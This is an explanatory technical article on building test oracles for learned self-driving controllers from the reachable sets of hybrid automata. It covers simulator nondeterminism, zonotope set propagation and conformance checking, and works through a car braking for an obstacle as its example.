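# Reachable-set test oracles from hybrid automata for learned driving controllers

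## Why can one expected run not judge a controller that varies?

A reachable-set test oracle is a procedure for judging vehicle tests. It uses a mathematical model to compute every state the vehicle could be in at each moment of the test, and fails any run in which the vehicle leaves those states. It is meant to give sound verdicts on tests that come out differently each time, as tests of self-driving cars often do.

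Most such tests take place in a simulator, where a crash does no harm. A test scenario fixes the road, the weather, the other traffic, and the car's start and destination. The simulator advances the virtual world in small steps, commonly a twentieth of a second long. At each step it sends sensor readings to the driving software, receives commands for throttle, brake and steering, and moves everything accordingly. A *run* is one execution of a scenario, recorded as measurements over time. The *test oracle* is the procedure for deciding whether a run passed or failed.

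The *controller* is the part of the software that turns measurements into commands. In older designs, engineers write its rules by hand. A *learned controller* is trained instead. It is usually a neural network, a function with a very large number of adjustable weights, which a training program tunes until the network imitates recorded drives or scores highly in simulation.

The simplest test oracle compares a program's output with one stored expected result. This works for a program that sorts a list, but Sadri-Moshkenani, Bradley and Rothermel (2023), in *Test Case Generation and Test Oracle Support for Testing CPSs*, explain why it works badly for machines that keep interacting with their surroundings. If a robot's task is to reach a target without hitting anything, many paths may be correct, and an oracle that stores only one of them fails all the others. A learned driving controller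 adds another problem because it can take a different path each time it runs the same scenario. An engineer could approve one run and store it as the expected result, only for the same software to fail the test on a later run.

### Where the differences come from

Some controllers, called *stochastic policies*, are designed to draw each action from a probability distribution. In the same situation, one might brake gently seven times in ten and hard the other three. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, tested a robot arm with such a controller, a large model called GR00T N1.7 that takes in camera images and written instructions. The model generates each movement by transforming random noise, so the same instruction and starting position can lead to different movements. Each difference changes the next camera image, which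 changes the next movement.

In *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) measured variation between runs for cars too, running one hard-braking scenario three times with each of two drivers. The rule-based driver, PDM-Lite, reproduced its speed profile exactly. Think2Drive was trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a reward), and its speed varied between runs with an average standard deviation of 3.02 m/s, about 11 km/h. Three runs of one scenario are very little evidence, and the figures alone don't show whether sampled actions or something else caused the variation. PDM-Lite does serve as a control, though, because the simulator repeated itself in that scenario when the driver did.

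A controller can vary from run to run without being random. A neural network with fixed weights normally returns the same command for the same input, but its input is hardly ever the same. In *An Efficient Method for Testing Autonomous Driving Software against Nondeterministic Influences*, Minnerup (2017) lists inaccurate sensors, inaccurate actuators and the behaviour of other road users as influences that driving software has to withstand. Some simulators imitate these on purpose. A virtual laser scanner may drop a few weak measurement points, and background drivers may pick their manoeuvres from a distribution fitted to real traffic. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin call this intentional nondeterminism in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*. It is manageable because a tester can fix the random seed (the number from which a program generates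 its pseudo-random draws) and get the same draws again.

Timing is harder to control. Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, has separate modules for tasks such as perception, prediction and planning, which exchange messages. Each module runs at its own pace, and the planner uses whatever messages have arrived when it runs. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recorded these messages and used them to test the planner separately from its timing. The initial simulations produced about 231,000 planned trajectories. Rerunning the same scenarios reproduced an average of 1,116 of them exactly, while feeding the planner its reconstructed inputs reproduced 224,888. So the planner itself was almost perfectly repeatable, and nearly all the variation came from when messages arrived.

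The remaining source of variation is the simulator. Several popular simulators run on game engines, whose designers prioritised smooth graphics over exact repetition. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, measured the effect in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator built on the Unreal Engine. They ran six T-junction scenarios 1,000 times each, with no learned controller and with cars following fixed waypoints. Even so, the standard deviation of a road user's position reached 59 cm in the scenario where a car hit a pedestrian and 31 cm where two cars collided. It reached 3 and 7 cm in the two scenarios with cars but no collision, and stayed below a billionth of a millimetre with pedestrians alone.

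Chance and colleagues attribute much of this variation to computing load and to what happens after a collision. When they kept processor load at or below 75% and ended each run at the moment of collision, every deviation fell under 1 cm. The likely mechanism is that parallel tasks can finish in a different order when a machine is busy. Rounding errors are often blamed, but they don't cause variation on their own, because a computer that performs the same operations in the same order makes the same errors. A few matching reruns don't show that a test is stable. In one of the preliminary results, 997 of 1,000 repetitions were practically identical and three were off by more than 10 cm. A tester who stopped at 100 repetitions would have had about three chances in four of seeing none of those three.

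### How often the verdict changes

A few centimetres of scatter matters because verdicts also vary between runs. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran randomly generated tests ten times each in five combinations of simulator and driving software, and counted the flaky tests, meaning those that passed in some runs and failed in others. For the safety requirement with the worst result in each combination, the share of flaky tests was 1%, 6%, 16%, 40% and 74%.

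The data do not fully support blaming the neural networks for the high figures. The 74% came from the simulator BeamNG with its built-in driver. In CARLA, the lane-keeping verdict flipped in 40 of 100 tests for Transfuser, a single network that goes from sensor data straight to driving, and in 12 of 1,000 for Pylot, which combines several networks with a conventional controller. But their verdicts on keeping a distance from other vehicles flipped at similar rates, 4% and 6%.

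Osikowicz and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer software. They ran each of the 220 scenarios in Bench2Drive, a public benchmark for CARLA, ten times with TransFuser++, a successor of Transfuser. In 96 scenarios (43.6%), the number of rule violations differed from run to run. In 217, the recordings differed within the first three sets of sensor readings, before the car had done anything of note. These small differences then grew. In one scenario, a neighbouring vehicle sometimes pulled ahead and cut in, causing a severe crash that ended the drive. In other runs it stayed level or behind, so the contact was mild and the car finished its route. Collisions with other vehicles, which safety tests are meant to detect, were among the least repeatable results.

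The same study shows that a learned controller can be close to repeatable when the simulator is repeatable. In MetaDrive, a lighter simulator, a small neural network trained by reinforcement learning gave differing results in only 3 of 1,000 scenarios. Osikowicz and colleagues warn that the drivers and scenarios differ too much to compare the simulators fairly.

Huai and colleagues took 658 Apollo scenarios that had ended in a collision and ran each nine more times. The collision recurred in all nine reruns for only 471 of them. In one scenario, the car turned left from a lane meant for going straight, cut off a vehicle waiting at a red light and hit it, but in 16 of 20 simulations it stopped behind that vehicle. A tester who saw only one of those 16 simulations would have recorded the scenario as passed.

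### Why the variation has to stay in the test

Testers have tried discarding odd runs as simulator glitches. Amini and colleagues checked whether that would be fair by watching videos of all ten reruns for 40 flaky tests. A rerun broke the laws of physics in only one of the 40 tests, when the street vanished from under the car. The rest showed behavior a real driving system might produce, such as failing to move off when the light turned green, so discarding those runs would discard evidence. Running each test only once also misses failures. In the BeamNG combination, a random search that ran every test ten times and kept the worst result found 669 tests with lane-keeping failures, against 240 for a search that ran every test once.

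Another way is to remove the variation. A tester can fix the seeds, keep the processors idle enough, or, like Huai and colleagues, separate the planner from the rest of the system so that each faulty plan becomes a small test that fails every time. This is excellent for debugging but weaker as a judgement on the car, because sensor noise and message timing vary again on the road, and a test with everything fixed covers only one of many possible runs. Removing all the variation is also difficult. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, evaluated seven driving agents in CARLA and found that a fixed seed does not reproduce a run. They gave up on repeatability and treated each run as an independent draw, using the draws to estimate, for example, how likely an agent is to attempt a gap of a given width.

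A related statistical approach is to average over many runs. In *A Language for Autonomous Vehicles Testing Oracles*, Evans, Soffa and Elbaum (2020) introduced a small language for writing oracles that score a recorded run by rules, such as deducting one point for every recorded moment above the speed limit. They used it to rank 474 student-written planners by their average score over thirty executions. An average is reasonable for ranking planners, but it doesn't determine whether any particular run passes. If a collision deducts five points and happens in one run of thirty, the average drops by a sixth of a point.

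Testers of learned driving controllers lack an oracle that allows for variation but can still identify a single run as wrong. Testers of discrete software, whose inputs and outputs are separate events, have had one for decades. Jan Tretmans, a Dutch computer scientist, defined it in the 1990s as a relation called ioco, short for input-output conformance. The tester writes a specification that states which outputs are allowed after each sequence of inputs and outputs. A program conforms if, after every sequence σ in the specification, it can produce only allowed outputs: out(program after σ) ⊆ out(specification after σ). Suppose the specification of a drinks machine allows tea or coffee after a coin. A machine that varies between the two conforms, as does one that always gives coffee, but one that gives soup does not. Tretmans also counted silence as an output, so a machine that keeps the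 coin and does nothing fails unless the specification allows silence at that point.

Because a car keeps moving, its test oracle needs a new range of allowed positions and speeds at every moment. A model that covers both continuous motion and sudden decisions is a natural source for these ranges. Sadri-Moshkenani and colleagues use such a model in a tool called HYTEST, whose oracle checks whether a system passes through an acceptable order of modes and transitions. A reachable-set oracle uses the same kind of model for a stricter check, comparing the measured quantities themselves with the allowed ranges.

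### A car brakes for an obstacle

The model is a *hybrid automaton*, which describes a system using a few discrete *modes*, with continuous motion inside each mode and jumps between them. A braking car is a simple example with all these parts. The car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and is 50 m from an obstacle. Its controller takes between 0.2 and 0.6 s to react, and then the car brakes at a constant rate between 6 and 8 m/s². These numbers are illustrative.

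This automaton has a mode "cruise", a mode "brake" and a final mode "stopped". Its variables are the position *x*, the speed *v*, a clock *c* that starts at zero, and the braking rate *b*.

- The *flow* of a mode is the set of equations for motion within it. In "cruise" the position grows at the rate *v* and the speed stays constant. In "brake" the position still grows at the rate *v*, while the speed falls at the rate *b*.
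- The *invariant* is the condition under which the system may remain in a mode. For "cruise" it is *c* ≤ 0.6, so the car cannot go on cruising after 0.6 s.
- The *guard* is the condition under which a switch may happen. From "cruise" to "brake" it is *c* ≥ 0.2.
- The *reset* is the change that a switch makes to the variables. Here it sets *b* to some value from 6 to 8.

Together, the guard and invariant allow the switch to happen at any instant within a 0.4 s window, and the reset lets *b* take any value in its range. The automaton assigns no probabilities to these choices, so it describes a family of runs, one for each combination of reaction time and braking rate. The *reachable set* at a given moment contains every state that some run in the family can have at that moment, across all allowed starts, inputs and disturbances. The sequence of these sets over the whole test is the *envelope*.

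The sets can take odd shapes. At 0.4 s, for instance, some members of the family are still cruising and others are already braking, so the reachable set contains states from two modes. For the verdict in this example the position is enough, and the position is easy to work out. If the car starts to brake at time τ, then until it stops its position at a later time *t* is

*x*(*t*) = 20*t* − ½*b*(*t* − τ)².

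The first term is the distance the car would cover without braking and the second is the distance that braking saves. A later reaction always puts the car further forward, and harder braking always holds it further back. The extremes therefore lie at the corners of the allowed ranges, and nothing in between needs checking. (Realistic models have no such convenient corners and need special algorithms.)

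With the earliest and hardest braking, the car travels 20 − ½ · 8 · 0.8² = 17.44 m in the first second and 27.04 m in the first two. With the latest and gentlest braking, it travels 20 − ½ · 6 · 0.4² = 19.52 m and 34.12 m over the same times. Braking from 20 m/s at the rate *b* takes 20²/(2*b*) = 200/*b* metres, so the car stops after 20τ + 200/*b* metres, which lies between 4 + 25 = 29.0 m and 12 + 33.3 = 45.3 m. Every run in the family therefore stops at least 4.7 m before the obstacle.

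Suppose a tester uses a single expected run from near the middle of the family, with a reaction time of 0.4 s and braking at 7.14 m/s², which stops at 36 m. She allows a tolerance of 2 m either way. On the next execution, the controller reacts after 0.5 s and the car brakes at 6.67 m/s². Both values are well inside the allowed ranges, and the car stops at 40 m with 10 m of clear road in front of it. The oracle still fails the run, because the car is 1.6 m ahead of the expected run at 2 s, exceeds the 2 m tolerance about a quarter of a second later, and stops 4 m past the expected point.

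No single tolerance around the expected run works, because the spread of possible positions grows from 2.08 m at 1 s to 7.08 m at 2 s and 16.3 m at rest. To accept every harmless stop up to 45.3 m, the tolerance would have to be 9.3 m. At 1 s, that tolerance would accept any position from 9.4 to 28.0 m, although the model allows a range of only 2.08 m. A car at 28 m after one second has sped up towards the obstacle. The envelope therefore has a different width at each moment.

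Even the narrow tolerance of 2 m, which fails the harmless run, passes some faulty ones. Suppose a fault delays the reaction to 0.8 s, outside the allowed window, and the brakes slow the car unusually hard, at 10 m/s². This car also stops at 36 m and is never more than 2 m from the expected run.

| | Expected run | Envelope | Harmless run (0.5 s, 6.67 m/s²) | Faulty run (0.8 s, 10 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
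| Position at 1 s | 18.71 m | 17.44 to 19.52 m | 19.17 m | 19.80 m |
| Position at 2 s | 30.86 m | 27.04 to 34.12 m | 32.50 m | 32.80 m |
| Position at rest | 36.0 m | 29.0 to 45.3 m | 40.0 m | 36.0 m |
| Verdict with 2 m tolerance | | | fail | pass |
| Verdict with the envelope | | | pass | fail |

Comparison with the expected run fails the harmless run and passes the faulty one. A rule against collisions would pass both. It would even pass a car that reacts just as late and has weak brakes (6 m/s²), which stops 0.7 m from the obstacle. The envelope fails both late cars at 1 s, when they are at 19.80 and 19.88 m and the furthest position the model allows is 19.52 m.

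## How is the envelope computed, and how is a run checked against it?

Models without corners like the braking car's need another way to find the envelope. Drawing it around the results of many random simulations can make it too small, because the simulations can miss rare behaviour, and the oracle would then fail runs that the model allows. In *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Chen and Sankaranarayanan simulated a hybrid automaton with four modes and three continuous variables 5,000 times, and one of the modes occurred in only 6 of the simulations. They also mention more realistic systems in which nearly 100 million random simulations missed a safety violation that a more exhaustive method found quite easily.

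The exact envelope usually can't be computed either. For all but the simplest classes of hybrid automata, whether the automaton can reach a given state is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm answers the question correctly in every case. Switching alone can make the problem undecidable. As Chen and Sankaranarayanan recount, Asarin, Maler and Pnueli proved this for systems with three or more variables that change at constant rates within each region. Nonlinear equations can also make it undecidable, even without switching.

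Engineers therefore compute an *over-approximation*, a set that is guaranteed to contain the reachable set and usually contains other states too. An oracle that uses this set never fails a run that the model allows, but it may pass some that the model does not allow.

### Moving a set through time

The usual method is *set propagation*, which Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021) review in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*. It moves the whole set of possible states forward by one short time step after another. Take a mode with linear motion, *ẋ* = *Ax* + *w*, where *x* is the list of variables, *A* is a fixed matrix, and *w* is a disturbance that may take any value in a known set. Without the disturbance, there is a matrix *M* that moves any state forward by one step of length *r*. With it, the set *R*(*t*) of possible states at time *t* becomes

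*R*(*t* + *r*) = *M R*(*t*) ⊕ *V*.

Here *V* contains everything the disturbance can add during one step, and ⊕ is the *Minkowski sum*, which adds every point of one set to every point of the other. The computation begins with the set of allowed starting states and repeats this line until the test ends.

A program has to carry out both operations thousands of times, so it needs a way of storing sets that makes them cheap. The common choice is the *zonotope*, a symmetric convex set with a centre *c* and a list of vectors *g*₁, …, *g*ₘ, its *generators*:

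*Z* = { *c* + β₁*g*₁ + … + βₘ*g*ₘ : every βᵢ lies between −1 and 1 }.

The program applies a matrix *M* to the whole set by multiplying the centre and each generator by *M*, because *M*(*c* + Σβᵢ*g*ᵢ) = *Mc* + Σβᵢ*Mg*ᵢ. It forms a Minkowski sum by adding the two centres and joining the two lists of generators. Neither operation requires the set's corners, which would take far more memory to store, since a box in 28 variables has about 268 million corners but only 28 generators.

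Suppose a car's position is known to within 0.5 m, its speed is 20 ± 1 m/s, and it brakes for half a second at a constant rate between 6 and 8 m/s². If states are written as (position, speed), the start set is a rectangle with centre (0, 20) and generators (0.5, 0) and (0, 1). In half a second, each extra 1 m/s of speed carries the car 0.5 m further, so the matrix moves the centre to (10, 20) and turns the generator (0, 1) into (0.5, 1). Braking at the middle rate of 7 m/s² then shifts the centre to (9.125, 16.5), and the uncertainty of ±1 m/s² adds a generator (0.125, 0.5).

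The result is a slanted hexagon covering positions from 8.0 to 10.25 m and speeds from 15 to 18 m/s. It excludes some combinations of position and speed, because a car that is far ahead probably started fast and is still fairly fast. The slant is useful when checking a run.

Sets computed only at separate moments can miss a collision between those moments. In *Set-Based Computation of Vehicle Behaviors for the Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Althoff and Dolan (2011) also compute a set for each whole time step. They take the convex hull of the sets at the start and end of the step, which would be enough if every path between them were straight, and then enlarge it to allow for curved paths and disturbances.

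### Why the computed set is too large

A car's equations of motion are nonlinear. For instance, its forward position changes at a rate equal to its speed times the cosine of its direction of travel. The standard remedy is to approximate the equations linearly around the middle of the current set and treat the largest possible approximation error as another disturbance.

The error depends on the size of the set, which itself depends on the error. Althoff and Dolan handle this circularity by guessing a bound on the error, computing the set with it, and checking that the error over that set stays within the bound. If it doesn't, the program splits the set into smaller pieces or stops and reports the manoeuvre as unsafe. With this kind of approximation, the error grows roughly with the square of the set's width, so a wide set has a large error, which widens the set further and can make it grow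 uncontrollably.

A measurement could pass an oracle built with one reachability tool and fail an oracle built with another, even if both use the same model and start set. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2025), from a yearly comparison of these tools, includes a nonlinear model of enzyme activity with seven variables. Its start set is a box that extends 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1 to either side of its centre. From the smallest box, all four tools that produced a result gave a range no wider than 0.01 for one variable at the end of the test. From the largest, the range was 0.031 wide with JuliaReach, 0.060 with CORA, 0.21 with Ariadne and 2.07 with DynIbex. All four ranges contain the true one, so the true range is at most 0.031 wide, and at least 98% of the widest range is unreachable. The comparison was not a contest for the tightest set, and other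 settings would have given other widths.

The excess grows over time even when the motion is linear. Each step adds generators, so the program occasionally has to shorten the list, typically by putting a box around the least important ones. The box contains some points that the original set did not, and the next step carries them along, which is called the *wrapping effect*. For example, a square turned by 45° needs an upright box √2 times as wide. After eight such turns, the square is back where it started, but if the program boxes it each time, the final box is 16 times as wide as the square. A car that weaves around the middle of its lane behaves similarly, because its sideways position and sideways speed alternate between large and small.

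Althoff and colleagues explain that, for linear motion with a fixed matrix, changing the order of computation avoids the wrapping effect entirely. For nonlinear motion, researchers are still improving how programs shorten the list of generators. *RAZeR* (Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner, 2026) looks one time step ahead to choose whether to box each surplus generator or absorb it by stretching the remaining ones. In eleven scenarios, this gave tighter sets in almost every case and took about 10% more computing time. Some of the same runs failed with established methods because the set exploded.

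### What happens at a mode switch

A guard adds further excess. In the braking example, the switch from "cruise" to "brake" may happen at any time from 0.2 to 0.6 s. With a time step of 0.1 s, four successive sets satisfy the guard. From each set, the program takes the part that satisfies the guard, applies the reset (here the choice of a braking rate from 6 to 8 m/s²), and starts a new branch in "brake" from the result. It also discards any part that violates the invariant. The program puts new branches on a waiting list and processes them one at a time until the list is empty. The envelope at a given moment is the union of all branches' sets at that moment.

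When a guard cuts off part of a zonotope, the remainder is generally not symmetric and so not a zonotope. Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot (2010), in *A Logical Product Approach to Zonotope Intersection*, point out that there is no best zonotope that encloses the remainder, so the program has to pick one of many imperfect enclosures.

The branches also multiply. If every switch produces four, five switches in a row produce 1,024. Programs usually prevent this by merging the branches of one switch into a single enclosing set, but a careless merge can make that set much too large. At the moment of the switch, the braking car is between 4 and 12 m, and the time is between 0.2 and 0.6 s. A box around these possibilities also includes impossible cases, such as a car at 12 m after 0.2 s or at 4 m after 0.6 s. Carrying this box forward to 1 s gives positions from 11.36 to 26.08 m, a range seven times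 as wide as the true one of 17.44 to 19.52 m. A zonotope with a slanted generator that ties 4 m of distance to 0.2 s of time would represent the possibilities exactly, but only because the car cruises at one known speed.

Geretti and colleagues report how the tools handled a similar guard in a model of a spacecraft approaching a station, where the approach may be aborted at any time between 120 and 150 minutes. CORA, JuliaReach and DynIbex finished in 35 to 147 seconds. Ariadne, which could not merge branches, produced so many that it never finished. In another problem, every run cuts through the lower half of a circular guard and some also clip its upper half. The area of the final set ranged from 0.00009 with JuliaReach to 0.0089 with CORA, about a hundredfold difference, though the rules required only an area below 0.01. Mode switches remain a weak point of the field, and *Hamilton-Jacobi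 Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) still describes computing reachable sets efficiently for nonlinear hybrid systems as difficult.

Existing tools can compute the envelope for a car without mode switches. The 2025 comparison included a car model with five variables that follows a planned path through recorded traffic, and CORA, JuliaReach and DynIbex all proved that it would not collide, in 150 to 357 seconds. These times are practical for testing because the envelope is needed only once for each scenario, or once for each run if the model takes the recorded planned path as its input.

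### Checking a measurement against the set

Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues (2016), in *Reachset Conformance Testing of Hybrid Automata*, worked out what such an envelope can establish about a real system. They compare a real system *S*ᵣ, which may also be a detailed simulation, with a simpler model *S*ₐ. The system is *reachset conformant* to the model if, for every input *u* and at every time *t*,

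Reachₜ(*S*ᵣ, *u*) ⊆ Reachₜ(*S*ₐ, *u*).

This means that at any given moment, the model can produce every output that the real system can. This condition is weaker than trace conformance, which requires every whole run of the system to be a run of the model, but it is enough to transfer safety from the model to the system. If the model's reachable set never meets a set of unsafe states, such as the positions an obstacle occupies, then neither does the system's reachable set, which lies inside the model's.

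Nobody can compute the reachable set of a real car, and a test run supplies only one point of it at each moment, so testing can refute conformance but cannot prove it. A refutation must also allow for measurement error. Suppose the true output always lies within a distance ε of the measured one. Roehm and colleagues then count a measurement as a refutation only if the whole ball of radius ε around it lies outside the over-approximated set. Otherwise, the true output may be inside the set.

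After one second, the late car from the braking example is at 19.80 m, and the envelope ends at 19.52 m. If ε is 0.1 m, the reading is at least 19.70 m, so the car must be at 19.60 m or beyond, and the run fails. If ε is 0.3 m, a reading of 19.80 m is compatible with a true position of 19.50 m, which is inside the envelope. The car is farthest beyond the envelope at 1.1 s, by 0.30 m, so accurate readings would never fail the run with an ε of 0.3 m.

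Measuring speed as well would expose it. At 0.8 s the late car is travelling at 20 m/s, while the model allows at most 18.8 m/s, and an ε of 0.5 m/s for speed is small enough to detect that 1.2 m/s difference.

A tester should compare each measurement with the reachable set for the moment it was taken. A collision check needs sets that cover whole time steps, but these are looser than necessary for checking a single measurement. For example, the set for the step from 1.00 to 1.05 s extends to 20.39 m, so the late car's position at 1.00 s would pass.

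### A test with shadows

With several variables, even checking whether a point lies inside a zonotope becomes hard. One exact method is to list all its flat faces, or facets, and check the point against each. A zonotope with *m* generators in *n* dimensions can have 2·C(*m*, *n* − 1) facets, where C counts the ways of choosing *n* − 1 generators from *m*. Roehm and colleagues note that accurate analyses sometimes need more than 1,000 generators. In six dimensions, 1,000 generators can produce about 16 trillion facets. A solver could instead search for values of the βᵢ that reproduce the measured point. *Sparsity-Promoting Reachability Analysis and Optimization of Constrained Zonotopes* (2025) notes that for constrained zonotopes, a more general family, this requires solving a linear program for every point, while checking a point against a set described by inequalities takes only simple arithmetic.

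Roehm and colleagues use inequalities, but only a few hundred of them. They choose a direction *d* and look at the shadow that the zonotope casts on a line in that direction. The *support function*, which gives the furthest point of the set in a direction, has a simple formula for zonotopes: *d*·*c* + Σ|*d*·*g*ᵢ|. The shadow therefore extends Σ|*d*·*g*ᵢ| to either side of the centre. If *y* is the measured output and

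|*d*·(*y* − *c*)| > Σ|*d*·*g*ᵢ| + ε‖*d*‖,

then the whole ball around *y* falls outside the shadow, and so the true output lies outside the zonotope. A single direction in which this happens is enough for a refutation. If it happens in none, the point may still be outside, hidden in a gap between the directions that the tester chose. More directions close more of these gaps and cost more time, but no choice of directions can produce a false refutation.

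The slanted hexagon shows why the directions matter. Suppose that after half a second of braking the car is at 10.0 m and travelling at 15.5 m/s. Both values are within range (8.0 to 10.25 m and 15 to 18 m/s), so checking each variable separately would pass the run. The direction *d* = (1, −0.5) gives the position minus half the speed. The centre has the value 0.875, and the generators contribute 0.5, 0 and 0.125, so the model allows values from 0.25 to 1.5. The measured value is 2.25, so the test fails the run, even with an ε of 0.2. This direction works so well because the unknown starting speed cancels out, and the car is too far ahead for its current speed whatever speed it started at.

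Directions need scaling when the variables have different units or ranges. Roehm and colleagues divide each variable by the width of the zonotope's bounding box along that variable. For a flat, ellipse-like zonotope with 20 generators, six evenly spaced directions gave an outline at most 9.8% too large in linear size, and scaling reduced that bound to 3.6%.

### The test on two models of a car

Roehm and colleagues' experiment uses two models that Althoff and Dolan introduced in *Reachability Computation of Low-Order Models* (2012). The simple one is a *bicycle model*, which treats the two front wheels as one wheel and the two rear wheels as another. Its six variables are the two position coordinates, the heading, the rate of turning, the speed, and the slip angle, which is the angle between where the car points and where it is going. The detailed model has 28 variables and includes roll,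 pitch, suspension and the spin of each wheel. In both models, a short hand-written control law uses noisy measurements to steer the car along a planned path. Neither paper involves a learned controller or a real car.

Althoff and Dolan wanted to know how much disturbance the bicycle model needs for its envelope to contain the detailed car's behaviour. They tested an evasive manoeuvre, a double lane change and a bend, all fairly close to the tyres' limits. To find extreme behaviour of the detailed car, they used a *rapidly exploring random tree*. This search picks a target state, starts from the nearest state already reached in simulation, and applies whichever of 64 combinations of extreme sensor errors and road friction brings the car closest to the target. They then put an axis-aligned box around each reachable set and enlarged the disturbance until every simulated state lay in its box.

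With road friction anywhere between 0.8 and 1, the bicycle model needed an extra deceleration of up to 1 m/s² and a start set enlarged by 5%. The extra deceleration accounts for the tyres slowing a sliding car, which the bicycle model leaves out. With friction fixed at 0.9, the model also needed a disturbance of the slip angle. Computing the fixed-friction envelope, which covers all runs of the bicycle model, took 2.97 s for a double lane change that lasts 5.48 s. A single simulation of the detailed model took 7.14 s.

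The bounding box is the weak part of this procedure. With six variables, it tests only six directions and misses anything visible only in a combination of variables, like the car at 10.0 m and 15.5 m/s. As a result, a disturbance could look large enough when it is too small.

Roehm and colleagues measured how often that happens. They generated 5,000 random two-second manoeuvres at 15 m/s and selected those whose envelopes added the most new territory, stopping once the selection covered 96% of the territory covered by all 5,000, which took four manoeuvres. At each of about 3,500 moments, the random tree supplied 70 states of the detailed car. They tried 257 values for the bound on each of the two disturbances and checked for which combinations they could prove that the detailed car leaves the envelope. They compared the bounding box with three sets of 600 directions, one spread over all pairs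 of variables, one over all triples, and one evenly over the six-dimensional space.

All three sets of 600 directions refuted clearly more combinations than the box did, with little difference between the sets. So the box check accepted some disturbance bounds that the finer check proved too small. The selected manoeuvres also did well against random selections of the same size, although one random selection refuted more, which the box check could not show. The size of the gain may not carry over to other cars, because it depends on these two models and a handful of manoeuvres, but for any car, adding directions to a check can only add refutations.

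### What a fail proves and what a pass proves

A refutation proves that the system did something the model cannot do, provided that ε bounds the measurement error, the computed set contains the reachable set, and the model received the same input as the system. It does not show whether the system or the model is at fault. Roehm and colleagues use the check to test models, so when a car leaves the envelope, they conclude that the model is too narrow. A tester who uses the same inequality as an oracle concludes instead that the car is at fault. That is reasonable only if there are independent grounds for trusting the model's bounds, and fitting those bounds is a separate problem.

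A pass proves much less than a failure. The computed set is larger than the reachable set, the chosen directions describe a still larger one, and the allowance for ε extends it again, so a faulty run can leave the reachable set and still pass. Even if the set were exact, a pass would show only that one run stayed inside it. Conformance is a claim about every run under every input, so a later run could still refute it after a thousand passes.

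### Leaving the envelope and touching the obstacle

Checking whether a run left the envelope compares the car with the model on that run. Before anyone drives the car, a program can separately check whether the envelope touches the unsafe set, because this check compares the model with the surroundings.

Althoff and Dolan checked whether a car could safely swerve around a pedestrian while another car approached. They enlarged the set of the swerving car's possible positions to account for its body, 4.5 by 1.8 m, and its uncertain heading. They assumed that the oncoming car keeps to its lane and drives at most 20% above the speed limit. The areas that the two cars could occupy at any given time never overlapped, and the swerving car stayed within the edges of the road, so the manoeuvre was safe for every run of the model.

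If the sets do overlap, the result is uncertain, because the overlap may consist entirely of states that only the over-approximation contains. If a program computed the braking car's furthest stopping point as 52 m when the true figure is 45.3 m, its envelope would reach an obstacle at 50 m, although no run of the model does. Chen and Sankaranarayanan note that set propagation cannot produce a concrete run that leads to the unsafe state, so the tester cannot use it to confirm that the danger is real. Treating every overlap as dangerous is sensible on the road, where the worst result of a false alarm is usually an unnecessary stop. In a test, the same rule would fail a car even when the overlap came only from the program's imprecision.

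A run can leave the envelope and still be safe. Suppose the car reacts after 0.1 s, sooner than the model allows, and brakes at 8 m/s². After one second it is at 16.76 m, short of the 17.44 m where the envelope begins, so the oracle fails it. Yet it stops at 27 m with 23 m to spare, a wider margin than any run of the model achieves. The failure is still worth investigating, because a car that brakes before its controller should have been able to react may be braking for something that isn't there, which would endanger a driver close behind.

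The reverse happens if the obstacle stands at 45 m. The envelope then reaches it, because the latest reaction with the gentlest braking takes the car to 45.3 m. The harmless run from the earlier comparison stays inside the envelope and stops at 40 m, so it passes the oracle and hits nothing, even though the model also allows runs that crash.

With the obstacle back at 50 m, the model is safe, and so is the real car as long as it conforms to the model. Once a run leaves the envelope, the model no longer guarantees the car's safety, even if that run ends without a collision. The car with the late reaction and weak brakes stopped 0.7 m before the obstacle, but the model doesn't rule out a slightly later reaction on the next run. An oracle therefore needs to report separately whether the run left the envelope, whether the envelope touches the unsafe set, and whether the car hit anything.

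## What can be wrong with a run that stays inside the envelope?

A run can stay inside the envelope even if the model could not produce it, because the envelope holds one set for each moment and no record of how the vehicle gets from one set to the next. Suppose the braking car from the earlier example has travelled 19.5 m after one second and 27.1 m after two. Both readings pass, since the model allows 17.44 to 19.52 m at one second and 27.04 to 34.12 m at two, but no single run of the model contains both.

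To be at 19.5 m after one second, the car must have lost 0.5 m to braking, so ½*b*(1 − τ)² = 0.5. Within the allowed ranges, only reaction times from 0.59 to 0.60 s and braking rates from 6 to 6.25 m/s² satisfy this equation. Any such car is between 33.9 and 34.1 m after two seconds. The automaton keeps the braking rate constant, but even if the rate could change, the car would reach at least 32.8 m. The reading of 27.1 m matches a different car, one that reacted after 0.2 s and braked at almost 8 m/s².

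A real car at 19.5 m, travelling at 17.5 m/s, would need to brake at about 20 m/s² to be at 27.1 m a second later, which is roughly twice what tyres can manage on dry asphalt. A faulty position sensor is a more likely explanation, and a tester would want to know about that too.

More frequent readings help only a little. The car that brakes at 20 m/s² stays within the allowed positions for that whole second. It then stands still at 27.1 m and leaves the envelope just after 2 s, because even the hardest-braking car in the model rolls on to 29 m. A car that brakes at 10 m/s² from the one-second mark never leaves the envelope, although it brakes a quarter harder than the model allows. It stops at 34.8 m, and its position and speed each stay within the model's range throughout.

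Checking position and speed together, as with the slanted hexagon, catches this milder case. After two seconds the car is at 32.0 m and travelling at 7.5 m/s, while a model car at that speed is at 30.2 m at most. The check works because the example is so small that position and speed determine when the car began to brake and how hard. In a model with more unknowns than measured quantities, the measurements would not determine all the unknowns.

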